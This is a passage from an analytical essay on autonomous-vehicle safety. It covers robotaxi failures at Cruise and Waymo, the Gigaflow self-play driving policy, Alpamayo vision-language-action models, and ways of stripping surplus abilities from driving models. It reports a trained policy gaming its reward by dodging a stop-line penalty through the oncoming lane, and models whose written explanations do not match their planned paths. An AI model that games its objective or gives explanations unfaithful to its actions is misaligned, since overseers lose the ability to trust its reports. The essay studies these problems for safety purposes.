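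The car can also stop and get help when it is unsure, and Koopman told Fortune that developers generally program these vehicles to do so. This works for a city taxi, but it does not show that driving can do without general intelligence, because the remote worker who looks at the video and decides that the man with the flag is a real road worker is using general intelligence. Waymo's record therefore supports a narrower claim, that a taxi in a mapped city can drive with very little general intelligence on board if people supply the rest on request.

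Much of the dispute is about whether the people who assist robotaxis remotely count as part of the driver. If they do, robotaxis have not shown that driving is possible without general intelligence. If they don't, a Level 5 car is still harder to build than a robotaxi in one respect, because it must also cope on roads with no signal. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, so how much understanding it would need on board is still unknown. Relying on remote staff for general intelligence is attractive to a designer who wants to avoid giving the car surplus abilities, provided the staff can keep up with requests for help.

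### Self-play and the six-million-parameter driver

The evidence about ordinary driving is better. In self-play, copies of one program practise together and improve by trial and error, as programs have done with chess and Go. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Apple, applies this method to traffic. The team's simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 road users on a map, and a single neural network controls all of them, from trucks to pedestrians.

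Each simulated road user earns a reward for reaching its destination and loses points for collisions, running red lights and stop signs, and harsh acceleration. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary at random, so some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few drive against the traffic. None can observe another's destination or weights, so the network has to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours, and it does so without recordings of human driving.

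One full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million kilometres, the computing for the run cost less than $8,000. The finished network has six million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At four bytes each, they would take up 24 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. The network has no separate planning module, yet it took another route when the team blocked the road 156 metres ahead.

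The network beat the previous best result on each of three established benchmarks without training on any of them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of 1 to 3 km with hand-designed hazards | Driving scores of 93, 99 and 92 out of 100 on three sets of routes |
| nuPlan | Short scenes based on recorded traffic | 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes |
| Waymax | Short scenes based on Waymo's recordings | 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes |

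The CARLA scores are as listed in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined the collisions and judged that the network could have avoided only five of the 187 in Waymax and none of the 15 in nuPlan. Most of the rest began with vehicles already overlapping or involved simulated traffic that swerved into the car. The researchers were assessing their own network, although they released videos of the collisions. In longer simulated runs, the network averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. That figure is a poor guide to real streets, because every other road user was a copy of the same network, with its settings adjusted to put safety first.

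The study assumes that perception works, although Chakra attributes many fatal crashes of automated vehicles to perception failures. The simulator gives each driver a list of the nearest road users with their sizes, positions, headings and speeds, along with the lanes, the road edges and the state of the traffic lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added some noise and limited how much each driver could observe, but they acknowledge that a working vehicle would need a much more realistic model of sensing. *Pictura* (2026) states that very few on-board sensors, if any, could supply the information the simulator provides. Newer work is trying to solve this problem, and the system in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) learns from simulated images instead of lists.

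Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu. The better of their networks at completing CARLA routes had about 640,000 parameters and trained on 57 years of driving, less than 1% of Gigaflow's experience. It collided with other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did. But its driving score on one set of CARLA routes was only 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93, partly because it broke traffic rules.

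Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations and attributed about 84% to a difference between their simulator and CARLA over when a car counts as having run the light. In the other 16%, the car avoided their simulator's penalty for crossing a red stop line. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car drove around it through the oncoming lane. The car also ran stop signs, because the training included no reward for stopping at them. It usually gave way when another vehicle was coming and otherwise drove through.

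These results suggest that steering around other traffic takes surprisingly little intelligence once the car has perceived its surroundings, and that a car can learn to do it without learning the law. It is less certain that the learned style would suit real streets. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained purely for reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. Gigaflow's list of inputs also has no entry for a flashing stop arm, smoke, standing water or a person lying under the car. A network can't respond to something its input doesn't represent, however intelligent it is, and several of the worst robotaxi failures involved such things.

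### The pedestrian under the Cruise taxi

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman and then dragged her. The sequence went as follows.

1. At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver hit the woman on Market Street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of the taxi, which was in the next lane.
2. Until that first impact, the taxi had detected and tracked her accurately, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. But its programming did not allow for a pedestrian in another lane who was about to be struck, as Carnegie Mellon researchers found in an analysis that FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* summarises.
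3. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software lost track of her.
4. A component called the Collision Detection Subsystem then had to choose between staying put and pulling out of traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* describes the component, and a companion document from NHTSA lists what its choice depended on, including who was involved, where the impact fell and how severe it seemed.
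5. The software had some of these facts wrong. The engineering firm Exponent, whose report Cruise commissioned, found errors about the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and the position of the car itself. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* also reports the firm's view that a human driver would have done better.
6. The taxi pulled over, reaching 7 mph and dragging her about 20 feet. It came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived.

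Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, but *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the manoeuvre went wrong because the car did not detect the person underneath it.

Better prediction might have made the taxi slow down before the woman fell into its path, but few designers would rely on a car to predict other people's collisions. Sensors under the body might have detected her afterwards. The simplest remedy would have been a fixed rule to keep the car still after any contact that might involve a person, until someone confirms that it is safe to move. Any contact should trigger the rule if the car has recently tracked a pedestrian nearby. A rule that applied only when the software detected a frontal collision with a pedestrian with high confidence could have failed here, because the software misidentified the impact.

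Remote assistance could have provided the confirmation, but the car did not need the remote team's permission to move. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the team seems to have known about the dragging almost immediately, so people who might have prevented it may have been only seconds away.

The taxi needed to know that a person who disappears under the bonnet is still there, as any driver does. It did not need to understand people in general, because engineers can build this knowledge into a tracker, which can keep a missing pedestrian on its list until it has evidence that she has left. But someone has to think of the case beforehand, and broad understanding would have an advantage over a list of rules in cases that nobody thought of.

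Cruise's recall covered 950 of its driving systems. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's later account, this was partly because regulators said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise afterwards admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too soon. Waymo attributed this to two features that were each reasonable on their own, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

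Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus and move out of the way.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a special update and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the report eight days later. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the behaviour.

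The school district's figures were worse. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passings. In a letter quoted by FreightWaves, the district wrote that five of the 19 happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. The last citation in Waymo's count was on 14 November, during the update's rollout, so some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received it. The update may also not have fully worked, or some passings may have had another cause.

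These cars lacked an order of priority between two rules, staying stopped for a school bus and getting out of a bus's way. Waymo's remedy now puts staying stopped first. The cars had already slowed or stopped for the buses, so they did not need better sensing to notice them. Better prediction would have been an unreliable remedy, because a change intended to improve prediction had set off the problem. Remote assistance would not have helped much if the software assigned high confidence to going.

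A person who understands why school buses stop would never have thought of driving off to be polite. This is only a weak argument for broad understanding, because the law is precise and a short rule can express most of it. The rule does need exceptions; for example, many states do not require traffic on the far side of a divided highway to stop. Each exception or new feature adds another chance of conflict, and Chakra notes that flaws in complex driving systems routinely arise where subsystems meet.

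### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut of 20 December 2025 tested the idea of keeping general intelligence in an office. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced its remote checks at dark traffic signals out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director testified that the cars had coped with the early stages of the outage. Problems came in the evening, as the number of checks grew and replies slowed. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo's data for regulators showed 1,593 stoppages, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. The county transportation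 authority, SFCTA, took this to mean that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo said just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once.

A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose 800 cars are in the area, each needs a check after every eight minutes of driving, and each check occupies an assistant for one minute. If no car had to wait for an assistant, each would complete a cycle in nine minutes, and the cars would make about 89 requests a minute. Seventy assistants can answer only 70 a minute, so a queue forms until each cycle takes 800 ÷ 70, or about 11.4 minutes. Each car stands still for 3.4 of those minutes, so about 240 cars are blocking the road at any moment. If the cars needed a check only after every 16 minutes of driving, they would make about 47 requests a minute, and the queue would almost vanish.

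The numbers of cars and assistants come from the hearing, and the rest are assumptions. The 800 cars were not all in the area at once, and some assistants may have been off duty or unavailable to help San Francisco. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many assistants it has for each car. A modest reduction in requests can have a large effect once the staff are near their limit.

According to SFCTA's summary, the consequences included at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve manually, an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes, and robotaxis in the way of firefighters at two fires. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one department employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

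Several remedies would have helped without making the car more generally intelligent. A car that knows about a regional outage can apply the four-way-stop rule without requesting a check, and Waymo said it was sending its fleet that information. More staff or a better way to prioritize requests would have shortened the queue. Waymo could also have narrowed the domain earlier by suspending the service. It held off because it wanted passengers to finish their trips and because the power company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

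In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith considers a car Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. If it merely pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label. On this view, a robotaxi must be able to get out of a junction without help, and some of Waymo's cars did not show that ability that night. Axios reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. Where that happened, extra staff could not have helped, because the outage that made the cars need remote assistance had also cut them off from it.

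### The next case on the list

The same analysis applies to other failures. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Detection was working, so the car needed a stricter rule or an operating domain that excluded flood-prone roads in heavy rain. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke, which is a gap in sensing.

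Engadget also mentions robotaxis driving into police standoffs. These cases come closest to requiring broad understanding, because the danger comes from what people in the street are doing. But the police know where the standoff is, and a recent California law provides for emergency geofences, which let first responders tell driverless cars to keep out of an area. A geofence narrows the car's domain for an hour or two, so the car doesn't have to interpret the scene.

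All these failures have a fairly simple remedy in hindsight, which supports the view that narrow competences are enough for a robotaxi. But rules are harder to write before a failure than after it, so the argument depends on how quickly new kinds of failure keep appearing as the list of rules grows. Within months of its recall over school buses, Waymo issued others over flooded roads and construction zones, so new kinds were still appearing by the summer of 2026. If the rate never slows, that would be a good reason to want more understanding somewhere in the system, though not necessarily on board.

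### A shuttle, a taxi and a car for everywhere

There is no agreed measure of how much intelligence a vehicle has or how much its roads require. SAE International's levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the vehicle, and crash rates measure results without showing which abilities produced them. The size of the network is no better a guide, since Sisask and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that larger models were hardly more capable. Chakra expects vehicle assessments to become more like IQ tests than like today's standardised safety tests. But an IQ-style score may hide dangerous weaknesses, because it combines many abilities into one number. A car that was excellent at prediction but could not interpret a school bus's stop arm would still get a good average score.

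A list of competences is less tidy but more useful. The table compares three imaginary vehicles. The shuttle runs on a fixed two-kilometre loop at up to 20 km/h, in daylight and dry weather, with staff a few minutes away. Brooks describes a similar shuttle, which carried eight passengers and two stewards in a trial on the beachside walkways of Glenelg, South Australia. The taxi serves one mapped city at up to 50 km/h and does not operate in snow or floods. The last vehicle is meant to go anywhere a person could drive, at up to 120 km/h.

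Even if nothing else changes, a faster vehicle needs sensors that can detect obstacles farther away. If a vehicle takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at *a* metres per second squared from a speed of *v* metres per second, it stops in *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres. The table uses a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared.

| | Fixed-route shuttle | City robotaxi | Car meant to drive anywhere |
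|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance from top speed | 6 m | 26 m | 128 m, or nearly 300 m on snow that allows braking at only 2 m/s² |
| Knowing where it is | Follow one surveyed line | Use a detailed map and notice when it is out of date | Manage without a reliable map |
| Sensing | Detect anything solid near its path | Also recognise signals, stop arms, cones, smoke and water | Also judge ice, potholes, animals and unfamiliar signs |
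| Prediction | Assume that anyone close may step out | Several seconds ahead in dense traffic | The same, at higher speeds and under unfamiliar local customs |
| Traffic rules | A handful, for its own crossings | One city's rules, with an order of priority | Every region's rules, including unwritten ones |
| After possible contact with a person | Stay still until someone confirms it is safe | The same | The same, perhaps with nobody to confirm it |
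| Failed signals or police directions | Stop and wait for staff | Fixed rule for signals, remote help for police | Work it out on board when no help is available |
| Remote assistance | Useful but rarely urgent | Necessary, with enough staff for a citywide event | Useful where there is a signal |
| Broad understanding on board | None | Little or none, if people can supply it | Probably some, but nobody knows how much |

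The entries are judgements, and a developer would need a much longer list with evidence for each line. The shuttle could use a design that most people wouldn't call intelligent. It can treat a cardboard box and a toddler alike, because it moves slowly enough to stop for both. The taxi can't stop for every plastic bag without disrupting the traffic behind it, so it has to tell objects apart. No entry in any column requires the surplus abilities in the threat model.

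Much of the difference between the taxi and the car meant to drive anywhere comes from the support the taxi has outside the vehicle: a current map, a person who can answer, and an operator who can suspend the service. A developer who wants to widen the domain could try extending that support before adding intelligence on board. For example, a satellite link for remote assistance on rural roads might reduce the car's need for broad understanding by more than a larger driving model would improve that understanding. The link wouldn't help with decisions that can't wait, and the car would still need somewhere safe to stop when the link failed.

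## Choosing a driving model and removing abilities it does not need

Outside support can reduce how much intelligence a vehicle needs on board, but the vehicle still needs its own driving model. That model is the most likely source of surplus abilities, especially if the developer starts from a general-purpose model. A designer has to decide what kind of model to start from, and then what to remove before installing it in a car.

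### Three kinds of driving model

The taxi waiting to turn left had a modular design, with separate software for perception, prediction and planning. Engineers can read the data that passes between these modules. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, point out that errors in one module carry over into later ones. If perception places a cyclist a metre too far to the left, the planner works with the wrong position. They also note that hand-written interfaces between modules cope badly with situations nobody planned for.

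A vision-action model replaces the chain with one network that turns camera images directly into a path or into steering and pedal commands. It learns by imitating human drivers or by trial and error. This removes the hand-written interfaces, but Hu and colleagues describe such models as "black boxes" that remain fragile in rare situations. They also cannot take instructions in words.

A vision-language-action model is built around a vision-language model, a network that has learned from images and text together and can usually describe a picture or answer questions about it. Hu and colleagues write this as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)), where *x* is the inputs (images, the car's own motion, perhaps a written instruction), *F* is the vision-language model, and *H* is a smaller part that converts the result into a driving action *a*. Nearly all the abilities that driving doesn't need are in *F*. In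 many designs *H* can produce only a path, but in some the model outputs driving commands as ordinary text, which is much less restricted.

The table compares the three designs. Several entries come from Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models from the chip company NVIDIA.

| | Separate modules | Vision-action model | Vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera, radar and lidar data, usually a map | Mostly camera images, plus the car's own motion | The same, plus text such as a navigation instruction |
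| Outputs | Lists of objects and predictions, then a path | A path or control commands | A path, often with written reasoning and answers to questions |
| Size | No standard figure; the self-play planner had 6 million parameters, without perception | No standard figure; NVIDIA's path-only test versions had 0.5 and 3 billion | 0.5 to 10.5 billion in Alpamayo versions |
| Driving benefit | Strong results in structured surroundings | Learns from data without hand-written interfaces | Written reasoning cut path error by 5% in ordinary scenes and 13% in hard ones |
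| Surplus ability | Little, and fairly easy to find | Probably little, but hard to inspect | Language, general knowledge, answering questions |

Some developers combine designs in what Hu and colleagues call a dual system. A slow vision-language model chooses what the car should do, and a fast conventional planner works out how to do it. The planner can reject a suggestion that is physically impossible or would take the car off the road. The car still has abilities it does not need, but a simpler system checks the model's suggestions before the car acts on them.

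Engineers who could use either a small microcontroller or a full computer often choose the microcontroller because it has fewer ways to go wrong. It makes sense to choose a driving model the same way. Neither the fixed-route shuttle nor the city taxi clearly needs a vision-language model, so the case for using one is strongest in the car meant to drive anywhere.

### How Alpamayo works

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first of these models, describes how it gets from images to movement.

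1. The model receives two seconds of recent camera images and the car's recent motion.
2. A vision encoder turns each image into tokens, the units a language model works on. A small image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
3. The vision-language model, called Cosmos-Reason, takes these tokens together with any text. It writes a short explanation that ties something in the scene to a driving decision, such as slowing because the car in front has stopped.
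4. A smaller network, the action expert, produces 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature.
5. Ordinary arithmetic turns these numbers into a path.

In the last step, the speed changes by the acceleration times 0.1 seconds, and the heading changes by the curvature times the distance covered. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared around a bend with a 20-metre radius covers 0.99 metres in the next 0.1 seconds and turns by just under 3 degrees. This output of the network can only describe a path, although the path may be a bad one.

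The written explanation has no such limit. Training gives it some structure by tying the explanation in each example to at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a list of 15. But the words come from a general language model that could in principle write something else.

According to NVIDIA, the released version of Alpamayo 1 combines an 8.2-billion-parameter backbone with a 2.3-billion-parameter action expert, so about 78% of its parameters are in the backbone, which came from general training. It needs a graphics processor with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. About a thousand copies of Apple's self-play network would fit in that much memory, but that network never had to process images.

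Cosmos-Reason's general training covered much more than driving. It learned from 3.7 million questions and answers about images, while its set of driving videos supplied fewer than 1% as many examples. NVIDIA later added 100,000 driving examples, along with material on robotics, healthcare, manufacturing, retail and logistics. *Alpamayo-R1* argues that this breadth gives the model a physical common sense that carries over to driving. That is plausible for knowledge of how a ladder slides off a van, but less so for knowledge of the inside of a hospital. Abilities also transfer from driving to robotics, since NVIDIA (2026) has presented Alpamayo as a way to guide robots.

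### What the written reasoning adds

To test whether the explanations help, NVIDIA trained the same starting model in different ways. One version learned to produce only paths. Another also produced short manoeuvre labels from a fixed list of 14, such as "gentle decelerate" and "steer left". A third wrote full explanations. Each version proposed six paths for a scene, and the researchers measured the average distance between the best of the six and the path the human driver took over the next six seconds.

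| Average path error in metres | Ordinary scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, route given | Hard scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, route given | Ordinary scenes, 3 billion parameters, no route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 | 0.994 | 0.976 |
| Manoeuvre labels and path | 0.821 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Written reasoning and path | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.908 |
| Reduction from written reasoning | 4.8% | 12.7% | 7.0% |

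The improvement is modest, about 4 centimetres in ordinary scenes and 13 in hard ones. It may matter more than it seems to, because an average can hide a few large mistakes. Scoring only the best of six paths is also lenient, because a car has to pick one.

For a designer who wants less language on board, the middle row shows the results of using labels from a short fixed list. These labels gave about a third of the improvement in ordinary scenes, half in hard scenes and 70% in the larger model, but they slightly increased the error in the small model without a route. Giving the small path-only model the route cut its error by 14%, from 0.971 to 0.834 metres, which is more than written reasoning achieved in any of these tests. It would be better to give the car turn instructions than to add a language model to make up for their absence.

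All the versions started from the same network, so the comparison measures the effect of writing explanations but not the effect of the general training, which matters more when deciding whether to do without a vision-language model.

NVIDIA also let the model drive in simulation, where its mistakes affected the situations it faced next. The version with reasoning left the road 35% less often than the path-only version and had 25% fewer close encounters. But the test had only 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, or 25 minutes of driving, so a few different outcomes could change either percentage considerably. The other road users followed recorded paths regardless of what the car did. *Alpamayo-R1* reports successful drives on city streets and a delay of 99 milliseconds from input to path.

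### When the explanation and the path disagree

Written reasoning also seems useful because an engineer could read why a car did something, or software could check the reason before the car acted on it. This works only if the car's path follows from the explanation, and NVIDIA found that imitation alone did not ensure that. Its models sometimes cited things that weren't in the scene, or described one manoeuvre and planned another. So NVIDIA added a round of reinforcement learning, in which a model scored 1 if the manoeuvre it described matched its path and 0 if it didn't. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, this training raised consistency by 37%.

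*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the chip company Qualcomm, tested how well the link holds when the text input is imperfect. The team gave Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 slightly garbled text that kept its meaning, without changing the camera images. Only Alpamayo 1.5 had been trained with reinforcement learning.

| Share of cases changed by garbled text | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
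|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the explanation, single scenes | 76–89% | 42–63% |
| Path, single scenes | 34% | 12% |
| Meaning of the explanation, simulated drives | 48–62% | 40–44% |
| Path, simulated drives | 72% | 48% |

These rates measure how often garbling changed the model's path, not how often the vehicle crashed. A path counts as changed if the garbling added more than a set amount of error to the error the model would have made anyway. The tests covered 195 single scenes and 50 simulated drives. The researchers could try many garbled versions of each single scene, so the single-scene figures are closer to an upper limit. In the simulated drives, they used one random version at each step, and small errors had time to build up.

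Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in a model's explanation and changes in its path. Often one changed while the other stayed the same or nearly so. Alpamayo 1.5 was harder to disturb, but when garbling did change its explanation in a single scene, collisions tended to increase. Clearly written malicious text had little effect on either model.

The link between the model's explanation and its path may be stronger in normal driving than under garbled input. But people most need a reliable explanation when something has gone wrong, and this one seems least reliable then. An operator should therefore use a runtime checker to examine the path itself, rather than accept a sensible explanation as evidence that the path is safe.

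For one model, a short program that tidied the navigation text and matched it against a small vocabulary cut the rate of changed explanations in single scenes from 84% to 43%. A designer could go further and replace the text with a few numbered commands, so there would be no text to garble.

### Removing an ability or removing access to it

If a driving model can write commands that would break into another computer, a designer could keep its output from reaching any network. This removes the model's access but not its ability. The designer could instead change the model so that it can't write working commands, even if someone connects it to a network.

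Limits on access are usually easier to check, because an engineer can inspect the connections and the software that guards them. But an intruder or a careless update may restore access. Removing the ability would still protect people if that happened, but removal is much harder to confirm, because a model may fail to show an ability in a test and still have it. Five methods are available, and most are only partial solutions.

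| Method | What it changes | What it removes | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only on driving data | What the model learns in the first place | Ability | Later training on broader data |
| Distillation | What a smaller model copies from a larger one | Ability, if the small model starts empty | Starting from a small general model |
| Pruning | Which parts of the network remain | Some ability, unpredictably | Retraining the parts that remain |
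| Unlearning | How the model responds on chosen subjects | Sometimes only the ready use of an ability | A little further training |
| Freezing the model and restricting inputs and outputs | What can reach the model and leave it | Access | A new connection or an update |

Training a model only on driving data is the most direct way to keep it from learning abilities it does not need. Apple's self-play network is an extreme case, because its inputs and outputs give it no way to hold a conversation. What counts as driving data is less clear with camera images, which show shop signs, arguments and advertisements as well as traffic. A model that learns to read "road closed" may also learn to read other text.

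Filtering can also remove too much. Recordings of dangerous driving may help train a model, though a developer might reasonably leave them out so that the model doesn't imitate them. In *SafeAlign-VLA*, Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) marked moments when a collision was only a short time away, worked out a safer path for each by changing the car's speed, and trained a model on both the mistake and the correction. The model scored 89.1 on a benchmark called NAVSIM, 1.3% better than the same approach without the dangerous examples. In a separate test built around accidents, its collision rate was 3.36%. The gain is small, but it suggests that a filter should remove material unrelated to driving and keep the near-crashes, with labels that show what should have happened.

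Distillation trains a small student model to reproduce what a large teacher model does. If the student sees only driving scenes and copies only paths, it isn't trained to copy the teacher's knowledge of chemistry. NVIDIA originally proposed this use for Alpamayo. IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026) says the models would serve as teachers from which developers make smaller ones, "rather than running directly in-vehicle".

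The 500-million-parameter model's results come partly from distillation. NVIDIA used large models such as GPT-5 to label driving clips with the driving decision and its causes, then trained its much smaller model on those labels. With this training, the small model's error in hard scenes fell by 12.7%. It also picks up the large models' mistakes. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that the automatic labels include faulty causes, so people have to check a share of them.

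A small model can still have broad abilities. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces Alpamayo 2 Edge, a 2-billion-parameter model meant to run inside the car. It saves computation by writing explanations only when a situation calls for them. But it was built from a small general reasoning model and can still answer questions about what its cameras show, which driving does not require. A narrower student would start from random weights and produce only paths. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions one system along these lines, DiMA, which passes a vision-language model's knowledge to a planner that contains no language model.

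Pruning deletes the parts of a network that seem to contribute least, then retrains the rest to repair the damage. Driving models do appear to process more input than they need. In NVIDIA's tests, one way of compressing the camera input used up to 20 times fewer tokens with no loss in driving quality. Deleting what a model has learned is harder, because networks don't store each ability separately. The parts that read a temporary road sign probably help to read everything else.

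Pruning can also remove the ability to recognise rare events, which matters particularly for driving. Suppose engineers delete whatever stays inactive across 10,000 sample scenes, and one part of the network responds only to smoke, which appears in 1 scene in 100,000. The chance that the sample contains no smoke is about 90%, so the engineers will probably delete that part. They need to include rare scenes on purpose. A smaller parameter count also does not mean that the surplus is gone. Removing half of Alpamayo's backbone would still leave a network nearly 700 times the size of Apple's.

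Unlearning keeps the whole network but trains it to do badly on a chosen subject and as well as before on everything else. These aims conflict where the chosen subject overlaps with others. When unlearning fails, it is usually because the training blocks only the most obvious way to use an ability and leaves the rest of the ability in place, so a little further training brings it back.

Engineers can check whether unlearning removed an ability by trying to restore it. In a hypothetical multiple-choice test on breaking into networks, with four options per question, a model scores 80% before unlearning and 27% afterwards, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The engineers then train it briefly on related text, and it scores 70%. A similar model that never learned the subject scores only 35% after the same training. The 35-point difference suggests that much of the knowledge remained after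 unlearning.

We shouldn't expect ordinary driving training to erase abilities either. When NVIDIA applied reinforcement learning to Alpamayo, it included a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model, partly to preserve what that model had learned. This is sensible if the aim is good driving, but it works against removing abilities the car doesn't need. TMTPost's *英伟达发布Alpamayo 2 Super自动驾驶模型* (2026) reports that the licence for a later version, Alpamayo 2 Super, lets carmakers fine-tune it and sell what they make. Each carmaker that fine-tunes it would have to repeat the test afterwards, because a result for NVIDIA's version is weak evidence about the carmaker's own.

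Freezing the weights prevents the model in the car from learning from its trips, so every car keeps the version that engineers tested. Restricting inputs and outputs limits what that version can be asked and what it can affect. Alpamayo's two-second memory is a useful restriction. A model that receives two seconds of history and plans about six seconds ahead has no obvious place to keep a plan for tomorrow, unless someone adds longer-term memory.

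Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, use a general vision-language model to compare each camera image with two phrases, one like "hazard on the road" and one like "normal driving scene". They reduce the output to a single number, the difference between the two scores, which counts as a warning above a certain threshold. They tuned the thresholds on about 200 videos of unexpected hazards, such as a deer crossing the road, together with ordinary driving. The model may know a great deal about the world, but if the car uses the warning only to slow down, a mistake means a needless delay or a missed hazard. The car would still need its other safeguards for missed hazards.

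A model with frozen weights can still respond badly to an input that its designers never tried. In *ReasonBreak*, garbled text changed what Alpamayo did without altering any of its weights.

### The case for giving a vehicle more agency

All of this assumes that a vehicle should only drive. Yu, Frank and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility*. They distinguish autonomy from agency, and a car could have a lot of one and little of the other. By autonomy they mean carrying out tasks without outside control. Agency includes interpreting or forming goals, dealing with people, learning, and using outside tools.

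One proposal defines five levels of vehicle agency. Basic cruise control is Level 0. A Level 2 vehicle can respond to a request like "take me to a quiet place". A Level 4 vehicle can set its own goals within limits. It might detect a fault, contact repair shops, report a damaged road to the city and change how it behaves in future.

Their most persuasive example is a passenger who has a heart attack. A vehicle with little agency keeps driving to the original destination, while one with more could call for help and head for a hospital. They also suggest, in an argument they call "admittedly more speculative", that agency might explain why people learn to drive in tens of hours while automated vehicles need millions of miles of data. But people who start driving lessons have already spent 16 years or more learning how objects and other people move, so prior knowledge seems to explain more of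 the difference than agency does.

Yu and colleagues themselves warn that more agency is not automatically better and that an intermediate amount may be best. The risks they list include invented facts, drifting goals, too much trust from passengers and manipulation by outsiders. A vehicle that manages its own maintenance might override what its user wants, and one that tries to help in a public emergency might raise false alarms or get in the way of the police. They want clear legal limits on any such intervention.

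A Level 4 agent would have three of the six abilities to avoid under the threat model: planning beyond the trip, open-ended use of outside services, and changing its own future behaviour. Responding to the heart attack doesn't require the driving model to have any of them. Something has to notice that the passenger is ill, and someone has to be allowed to change the destination. The example is a good reason to give the taxi service some agency, but it doesn't show that the component that steers should have it. Yu and colleagues themselves expect conventional control to do the driving while agentic software handles higher-level aims.

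### Keeping the cabin assistant away from the controls

That agency belongs most naturally in the cabin's conversational assistant. The assistant needs many abilities the driving model should lack, including open conversation, internet access and perhaps a memory of what a passenger likes. If its words go straight to the driving model, that model is exposed to everything the assistant is. Teymoorianfard and colleagues name speech transcription and in-car dialogue systems among the likely sources of imperfect text, so a passenger's cold combined with window noise might be enough to cause trouble.

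Cutting the connection completely would have a cost. Greer and colleagues found that instructions of the kind a passenger might give, tied to things visible in the scene, reduced rare but severe planning failures. Passengers also have good reasons to want a say in where the car stops. The assistant should therefore be able to make requests, but not to command the steering or brakes. A workable arrangement could go like this:

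1. The passenger says, "Could you let me out by the pharmacy?"
2. The assistant turns this into one item from a short list, such as a request to pull over, and marks a place on the screen.
3. The passenger confirms it.
4. A simple program checks that the request is on the list and that the place is within the operational design domain.
5. The driving system receives a code and a pair of coordinates, and decides when and how it can stop safely.

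The driving system never receives the sentence. If the passenger collapses instead, the assistant can call the remote staff, who can authorise a hospital as the new destination. A physical button for stopping the vehicle or calling for help should work even if the assistant doesn't.

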